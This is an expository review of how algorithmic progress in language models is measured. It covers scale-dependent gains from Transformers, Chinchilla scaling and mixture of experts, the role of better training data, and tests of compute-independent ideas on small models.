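The retro Transformer comes close to that case. Its exponent is 0.089, so the modern version's advantage over it grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. Switching a Transformer from Adam to SGD also barely changed the exponent. Of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, only moving away from the LSTM made the curve substantially steeper.

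### From 10¹⁷ FLOP to 2023

To see how much of the factor of 22,000 this could explain, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023. They added estimates for mixture of experts and for Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between parameters and training text, and reduced the other gains to allow for their overlap. The combined gain was a factor of 3,360. Scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of it, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. These changes contributed a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

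The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' work put the total at 6,930, and their abstract in the listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives that figure. The 22,000 is about 6.5 times the newer figure, compared with about 3.2 times the original one. They suggest that better data, better tokens and many small improvements could explain the rest.

Neither total is very reliable. Epoch AI objected that the first version extrapolated over about five powers of ten, and that the relationship between gains and scale might change with scale. The largest LSTM in the latest version took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, so even the ratio at a loss of 4.4 in the table above seems to rely on extending the LSTM's curve beyond its data.

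Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slope matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they did not. The second test is too harsh because it also changes the losses they measured. But even the first range spans a factor of 74, and a 25% error in the gap is quite possible. The statistical error of the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, compared with a gap of 0.026, but it doesn't include any error from tuning the LSTM less well than the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings could change the slope.

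The small models and short training texts are further reasons for doubt. The largest LSTM had a state of 384 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters were in the table that represents the tokens, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent network itself. The training texts were 128 tokens long, and corrections flowed back through at most 32 tokens of the LSTM's history. A test on such short texts shows little about how either design handles long ones, where direct access to earlier words should matter most.

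The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In every variation of their analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla scaling, together accounted for most of the measured progress.

### Progress compared with what

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is hard to measure when an algorithm's gain depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, gives an example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the compute of 2025. The field switches to Transformers in 2018, then makes them bigger for seven years without improving them. An analysis that tracks efficiency over time would still show an extra tenfold gain from better algorithms.

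If compute budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the gain function f above grows by a factor of 4.1^0.28, or about 1.5. An unchanging Transformer would then appear to become about 50% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency grows exponentially relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over dense Transformers stays constant at a factor of about 2, so that growth rate is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with dense Transformers bears on whether researchers are still improving on the methods they already use.

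One or two old ideas and regular growth in compute would therefore produce the same steady exponential trend as an industry that finds new ideas at a regular pace. If old ideas and compute explain the trend, measured algorithmic progress should slow down when compute stops growing, even if researchers work just as hard. It might also speed up if someone found another design with a steeper curve. Forethought is more cautious, and considers the influence of scale-dependent algorithms only weak evidence against using past progress to estimate the size of future progress.

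### Whether there is a 22,000-fold gain to explain

The factor of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues took as their target may be far off. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions how the 2024 study separated better algorithms from more compute. The study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms in any given year. But some have better algorithms than others, and they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

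A developer with excellent methods may stop at a modest amount of training text because its model already leads, while a weaker rival uses far more to try to catch up. Large datasets then go together with poor methods in the records, so a statistical fit will show little benefit from extra text and overstate how much of the improvement came from the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the error is reversed and the fit understates progress.

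Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

One comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress was too high. The part of the loss that more text can remove falls as D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate has β in the denominator, so if the fitted β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Because the gains compound, dividing the yearly rate by nine would reduce a total factor of 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

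Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. But if the true total could be anywhere from 3 to well over 22,000, coming close to 22,000 does little to support an account. The evidence for scale dependence has to come from the training runs.

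Benchmark data might seem to offer an independent check. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability score S for each model. They then related it to training compute F:

S = k × log F + b

A higher b means better algorithms at every scale. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, with a range of 1 to 50 across the families.

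A scale-dependent idea would change k, the slope, and not only b. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test this, so they assumed a constant slope. Their three estimates show no upward trend, at 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The newest family therefore gained the least from extra compute, though they distrust that last figure. The comparison doesn't support the idea that later improvements to the Transformer also made the curve steeper, and it has no bearing on the LSTM because all three families are Transformers.

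### Better text as the rival explanation

Many people find the usual estimates of algorithmic progress hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about a factor of 10 a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would compound to a factor of about a million, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. One possible explanation is that the gains depend on scale. The other is that developers have learned to train on much better text.

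*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tests the second explanation directly. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They could not compare the models by loss because the models had learned from different text.

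At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a far larger part of the web and was selected by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

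These results contradict Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so they leave out the switch to the Transformer that produced most of the gain in the other account. Their results for later changes to the model agree quite well with the ablations, as both show only a small factor. The gains also overlap here. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44.

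Even so, they leave less for scale dependence to explain. Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed, but much of the progress that people notice is on benchmarks, where better text directly raises scores. Nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks at about 1/600 of the cost. By the forum post's rough guess, better text accounts for a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms for a factor of 5, with cheaper hardware and more efficient code making up the rest.

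But Patel and Han's experiments, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, are also far below the scale of leading models, and the balance could shift in either direction at larger scale. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, and that a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The Pile, one collection they tested, did worse than the 2019 text at small scale, but they expect its greater size to make it better for larger models. In a comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed a factor of 10 for their own dataset.

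Experiments at this scale may also understate the value of model improvements. Patel and Han think these improvements mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Some keep large models stable during training, and others let them handle longer texts or fit into the available memory. A small model that trains without trouble gains almost nothing from them, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP will show almost no benefit.

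Some of the progress from better data comes from distillation, which again relies on a larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned to imitate the larger model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency if the compute for BERT itself is left out.

Improved data also fits one recent observation better than scale dependence does. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Gains from ideas that help more as compute grows should have stalled that year, but better text and training problems could still increase what a model learns from the same compute.

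## Chinchilla scaling and mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest gain after the Transformer to Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between parameters and training text. It costs nothing extra to apply, and its benefit grows with compute. They treat the gain from mixture of experts as the same at every scale, but other researchers have found gains that shrink or grow with scale.

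### A larger model or more text

Under the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, doubling a model's parameters on a fixed compute budget means halving its training text. A model that is too large for its text doesn't get enough training to use its capacity, and one that is too small learns little from additional text. For each budget, some size in between gives the lowest loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first widely used rule for finding that size. They trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best size grew in proportion to C^0.73. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times as large but only double the text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, as Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal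 Scaling of Language Models*.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule would eventually fail, because at a large enough scale the predicted loss would fall below what the small amount of text it called for could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and considered that point very distant. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

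### The correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They analysed the results in three ways and found that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50, so parameters and training text should grow about equally. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. If compute increases a thousandfold, the 2020 rule makes the model about 155 times as large and the text 6.5 times as long, while the 2022 rule multiplies both by about 32.

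"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first tested its scaling rule at 10²¹ FLOP, where a model with 2.8 billion parameters ended with a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, close to the size the older rule recommended. The second test was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had taken about as much compute to train, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on all but four of 62 BIG-Bench tasks. With a quarter of the parameters, it also took much less compute to run.

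Some of Chinchilla's lead may have other causes. Its training used a slightly better algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the parameters, and these changes improved a 680-million-parameter model in a separate test. It was also trained on more text that could contain test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues had only one comparable pair of large models, but their smaller experiments support the same conclusion.

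### Why the small experiments misled

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate to fall over about 130 billion tokens in every run. When a small model had read the right amount of text, the rate had hardly fallen, so the loss was higher than a shorter schedule would have made it.

To test this explanation, Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method step by step. The table gives their exponents for one collection of web text. A second collection gave similar results.

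| Method | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 |
| Also counting the final layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates.

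The final layer of a language model scores every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in these experiments and 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend. Suppose the final layer has 8 million parameters, and a model grows from 10 million to 20 million parameters in total while its training text doubles. Compute quadruples, so size grows as compute to the power of 0.5. Without the final layer, size seems to grow sixfold, from 2 million to 12 million, and compute twelvefold, so the exponent appears to be 0.72.

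The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a low value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the ideal training run for the smallest models. Those models needed extra text to get past it, so the amount of text a model needs seemed to grow slowly with compute. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

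Learning-rate decay mattered little. Matching it to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final experiment reproduced the 2022 rule without any decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had therefore found a better rule but were mostly wrong about why the old one failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives a related explanation, attributing the error to extrapolating from the early part of training.

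In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song assumed that the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues was true. They simulated 20 models in the size range used in 2020 and left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of the count. The simulation gave an exponent close to 0.73. A researcher could therefore derive the wrong rule from accurate measurements by using small models and omitting those parameters.

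These distortions fade in larger models, but careful experiments can also avoid them in small ones. Porian and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a set of scaling runs and 2.0 × 10²⁰ for tuning, together about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. But they had the advantage of knowing which result they were trying to reproduce.

### What the old rule cost

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the 2020 rule wastes, using the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their models:

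L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms are the loss from having too few parameters and from having too little text. Gundlach and colleagues put the sizes recommended in 2020 into this formula and worked out how much less compute a well-balanced run would need for the same loss. The resulting gain is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,737.9 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

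At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the bracketed terms are 0.093 for size and 0.433 for text. Their sum, 0.526, raised to the power 6.512 is 0.0153. Multiplying this by 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ and by C gives a gain of 3.7.

The published constants are open to question. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The published fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted one implies about 20, which is close to the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The table shows the gain with both sets of constants.

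| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Gain, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 495 billion | 100 billion | 11 | 5.4 |

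Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler power-law approximation, but its estimates are far too low at these scales. It gives about 5 for GPT-3's compute, while the full equation gives 11.

With either set of constants, this is a hidden gain. Between 10¹⁸ and 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the old rule wastes less than 10% of the compute, because the two rules recommend similar model sizes there. Porian and colleagues stopped at the upper end of that range and describe their experiments as roughly the same scale as those of 2020. A researcher comparing the two rules directly at that scale would have seen almost no difference in loss, and would have had to measure the exponent carefully across many sizes to find the evidence.

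GPT-3 lost less than the table suggests because OpenAI didn't use the allocation in the last row. The company trained the model's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The equation uses the version of the 2020 rule for small batches, which make the best use of compute but slow down training. Kaplan and colleagues also have a formula for the larger batches developers use to save time, and for GPT-3's compute it gives about 280 billion tokens.

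The next table applies the loss formula to large models as their developers trained them. The last two columns show how many times more compute each model took than a well-balanced model with the same loss would need.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess compute, published constants | Excess compute, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
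| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Hoffmann and colleagues also list LaMDA as having 137 billion parameters and 168 billion training tokens. The compute figure for LaMDA in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* would imply about 670 billion tokens, but even that is only about 5 tokens per parameter.

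The models released between 2020 and 2022 therefore probably used 2 to 4 times as much compute as they needed in most cases, not 11 times. This is consistent with an earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which puts the gain from the new rule at a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM. The equation from Gundlach and colleagues would give a factor of about 26 at PaLM's compute, because it assumes a far more lopsided model than Google trained. All these figures become less reliable when a model has very little training text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula didn't describe them well, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

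Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. If Qwen2.5-7B was trained on all 18 trillion tokens, it used about 2,600 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to spend more on training a small model because each answer then costs less.

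### How mixture of experts works

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. Part of the layer is a block that processes each token separately, and a mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with several alternatives called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs.

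Training compute then depends on the parameters that each token uses, not on the total. For DeepSeek-V3, the N in 6 × N × D is 37 billion, not 671 billion. The model can store much more than a dense model trained with the same compute, although all 671 billion parameters still have to fit in memory. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others get little training, so developers have to balance the load. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run their own experiments on mixture of experts, partly because routing and balancing are hard to get right in small models.

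### Estimates from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues took their factor of 2 from earlier work. Riquelme and colleagues had found a factor slightly below 2 in image models, and a comparison by He at equal compute suggested a much smaller one. Muennighoff and colleagues reported larger gains for the language model OLMoE, but they didn't control for compute in the same way.

Clark and colleagues (2022) found that adding experts helps less as models get larger, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. According to Forethought, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found the opposite.

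| Estimate | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most 2, assumed constant |
| Clark and colleagues | Shrinks as models grow |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and growing |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | 7 at 10²² FLOP, and growing |

Part of the disagreement comes from the mistake about training text. Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that this may understate the benefit of experts. Extra experts add parameters, which help little when a model is mainly short of training text.

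The refitted loss formula illustrates this. Suppose adding experts helps as much as quadrupling the parameters. If every model trains on 100 billion tokens, the experts remove 25% of the avoidable loss at 1 billion parameters but only 10% at 100 billion. If every model instead gets 20 tokens per parameter, the experts remove 19% at the smaller size and 20% at the larger one. The experts are worth a fourfold increase in parameters in both cases, but their benefit appears to shrink with scale when the amount of text is fixed.

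The estimates also cover different designs. Fine-grained models have smaller experts than earlier designs and send each token to more of them. A router that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into eight lets the router pick 16 of 64 for about the same compute, with nearly 500 trillion combinations. A developer can also increase the number of experts as the model grows. A gain measured with one fixed design would miss any benefit from adapting the design to the scale.

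Design and training text may explain why later estimates of the gain are higher, but its size is still uncertain. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that it reaches 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and keeps growing, so it should be well above 20 at 10²² FLOP, yet *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates only 7 there. Forethought is unsure which growth rate is correct, but thinks both papers point to a gain that is larger than 2 and increases with compute. That seems more likely than a constant factor of 2 for current designs, since the evidence for a shrinking gain comes from experiments that held the training text fixed.

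Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total that Gundlach and colleagues can explain from 3,360 to about 12,000, and scale-dependent ideas would account for nearly all of it. But their total only covers progress up to 2023, before either paper with the higher estimates was published, so they exclude the newer ways of scaling the number of experts. The higher estimates are therefore more relevant to models such as DeepSeek-V3 than to progress up to 2023.

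## Ideas that do not need large models

Many of the improvements in today's language models already helped much smaller ones, and some helped the small ones more. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted seven well-known ideas by whether they need scale. They call an idea compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little or even harms the model at low compute. They estimated the gains mostly from published results.

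| Idea | Class | Estimated gain in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 |
| Sparse attention, in which each token consults only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model writes | Dependent | 1 |
| Rotary encoding of token order | Independent | 1.7 |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network | Independent | 1.67 |
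| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 1 |

The ideas with the largest gains are all classed as dependent on scale, but the Transformer doesn't fit that definition well. Its estimated 20-fold gain comes from a translation model that took only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as another model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The Transformer used less than 1/90,000 of GPT-3's training compute, so the gain was already large at small scale. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer well ahead on text with only a few million parameters.

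The upper estimate for mixture of experts is also weak because it compares the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which differ in their chips, their training text and much else.

### Tests on two small models

Sanderson and colleagues then tested every idea except the Transformer itself and mixture of experts. They added the ideas to a plain baseline, using versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning.

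The gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach that loss. With rotary encoding, the smaller model reached it after about 26,700 steps, a gain of 1.87. If a modified model never reached the baseline's final loss, the researchers used the modified model's best loss as the target for both models.

| Idea | Best loss, 50M | Gain, 50M | Best loss, 110M | Gain, 110M |
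|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.799 | 1 | 3.542 | 1 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06 | 3.532 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation and rotary encoding improve small models. Anyone with a single good GPU could have found either improvement, since the longest baseline run took about eight hours.

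FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise. It does the same attention calculation in chunks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, which saves time without changing what the model learns. The model should therefore need the same number of training steps, a true gain of 1, and the differences of 0.005 and 0.010 in loss are presumably chance.

### Multi-query attention

The results for multi-query attention are much harder to interpret. A Transformer layer runs several copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, in parallel. While generating text, the model has to store each head's keys and values for every earlier token. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, which divides the memory needed by the number of heads. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as an advance that made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat,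 and says later designs recovered most of that loss.

An early critic of the study objected that its experiments couldn't show whether multi-query attention depends on scale, because they measured only training loss and the method is meant to make a trained model cheaper to run. This objection seems right. In the original 2019 experiments, multi-query attention cut the time a small translation model took to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training speed and translation quality barely changed. The method therefore worked on a small model, but few people at the time may have cared how fast one ran. Its growing importance was also predictable, because anyone can calculate how much memory a larger model or a longer text will need.

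In the second version of their work, Sanderson and colleagues defend classifying multi-query attention as compute-dependent. They argue that it made training less efficient in the smaller model and was roughly neutral in the larger one, as a compute-dependent idea should. But the rise from 0.67 to 0.93 shows only that the harm shrank, not that a benefit would appear at larger scale.

Sparse attention may be better evidence than the paper claims. By the paper's definition, any model with a lower final loss than the baseline has a gain of at least 1, yet the table lists gains below 1 for two larger models with lower losses. The difference in loss is within the noise for multi-query attention, but for sparse attention it is 0.124, more than ten times the chance difference with FlashAttention. If the reported losses are right, sparse attention hurt performance at 50 million parameters and clearly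 helped at 110 million, so its threshold lies between those sizes and would still be low enough for almost any research group to reach.

### Where a gain is largest and where people find it

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, drew a stronger conclusion from an earlier version of this work, which he co-wrote. He argued that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms. If so, an AI system that tried to improve itself through small experiments would miss most of that gain.

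This conflates the scale at which an idea is most valuable with the scale at which somebody can find it. The same critic pointed out that the core ideas of the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all began in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, though modern versions may have taken much more. The second version of the study accepts that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments.

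In practice, it matters whether researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. A gain that grows along a regular curve is predictable, even if it starts below 1. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, who led the survey of techniques added after training, made a similar objection. Josephson replies that "small" now means something different. Leading companies can run trial experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and these experiments may be large enough to reveal a gain that an outside researcher would never see. That is plausible for hidden gains such as Chinchilla scaling, but it doesn't apply to the Transformer, which its inventors trained on a single machine with eight much older chips.

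### Gains that shrink

In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, the three ideas they call independent gave a combined gain of a factor of 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in one about twice its size. In both models the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains, so the drop comes from the individual ideas rather than from how they interact.

A fall that steep can't continue for long. If it did, these ideas would no longer help in a model with a billion parameters, but developers still use them or close relatives in models hundreds of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44 for rotary encoding at 3.6 million parameters, between the two values here, which also doesn't suggest a steady decline. Part of the drop may come from stopping every run after 50,000 steps. By then the two models had reached different stages of learning, so an idea that mostly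 speeds up the early stages would look better in one than in the other.

The choice of measure can reverse the trend, as it does for FlashAttention. Its gain in steps stayed at about 1, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger one, so the speed-up grew from about 1.3 to 1.5. Sanderson and colleagues class FlashAttention as independent, but it sped up training more in the larger model, and training speed is what it was designed to improve.

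Filtering training text may also help small models most, as Patel and Han suspect. The best filter in a small trial might then not be the best at full scale.

Gains that shrink as models grow are the opposite of gains that appear only in large models. They are easy to discover on a small budget, so they fit badly with the claim that cheap ideas need expensive models. But a company that screens ideas on small models will overrate the ones whose gains shrink, and it will have to pay for tests on larger models to learn which to reject.

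### What the ideas in today's models took to find

Barnett offers broader evidence, drawn from 36 innovations rather than seven examples. He found that researchers limited to eight H100s, however long they ran them, could have developed about half of the innovations. Limiting total compute to the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half.

The table shows that the two caps exclude different ideas. It gives his hardware figures in H100s, counting each H100 as about 1,000 trillion operations per second.

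| Idea | Year | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| PTD-P, which combines several ways to split up training | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
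| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not known |

ZeRO and PTD-P depend on scale, even though developing them took very few operations. They leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so testing them only required timing a few training steps, not training a whole model. But those steps had to run on a large cluster, and the methods are useless to someone with one chip.

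The experiments are also getting bigger. Excluding ideas that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and hardware by about 2.1. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. The work on multi-token prediction took more compute than training GPT-3. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

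This could mean that ideas that need little compute are running out, or that researchers with bigger budgets run bigger experiments. We can't tell which from these figures, because they measure how much compute people used, not how much they needed. Chinchilla scaling suggests the difference can be large. With hindsight, Porian and colleagues recovered the same rule using about one three-hundredth of the original compute. The compute used in experiments has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, so experiments have become smaller relative to the models they are meant to improve.

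Barnett's list contains only ideas that developers of large models adopted. It is therefore good evidence that people can find ideas for large models cheaply, but it doesn't show how many of those ideas help small models.

### A digit reader from 1989

Researchers can look for missed gains directly by adding modern ideas to an old model. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy did this with a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small grey images. Training took three days on a workstation of the time and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

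The original images are probably lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later and larger collection of handwritten digits. His rebuilt network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern ideas one after another.

| Change, added to the previous ones | Passes through the training images | Test images misread |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
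| Modern loss function for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW training algorithm, a variant of Adam | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, with a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

Together these ideas removed about 60% of the errors without making the network larger or slower to use. The modern loss function let the network fit every training image perfectly but didn't help on new ones, so the network was memorising. Most of the improvement came from two changes that reduce memorisation: shifting the images, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. More passes over the training images didn't help much without the shifts.

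With only 2,007 test images, a difference of five or ten errors may be chance, but the drop from 72 errors to 43 is too large for that. Shifting an image by a pixel needs no theory or special hardware, so it would have been easy to try in 1989 except for the training time. The final version needed almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the original workstation, so a researcher with one machine could have tried about 30 such runs in a year. Karpathy also knew in advance which ideas were worth trying.

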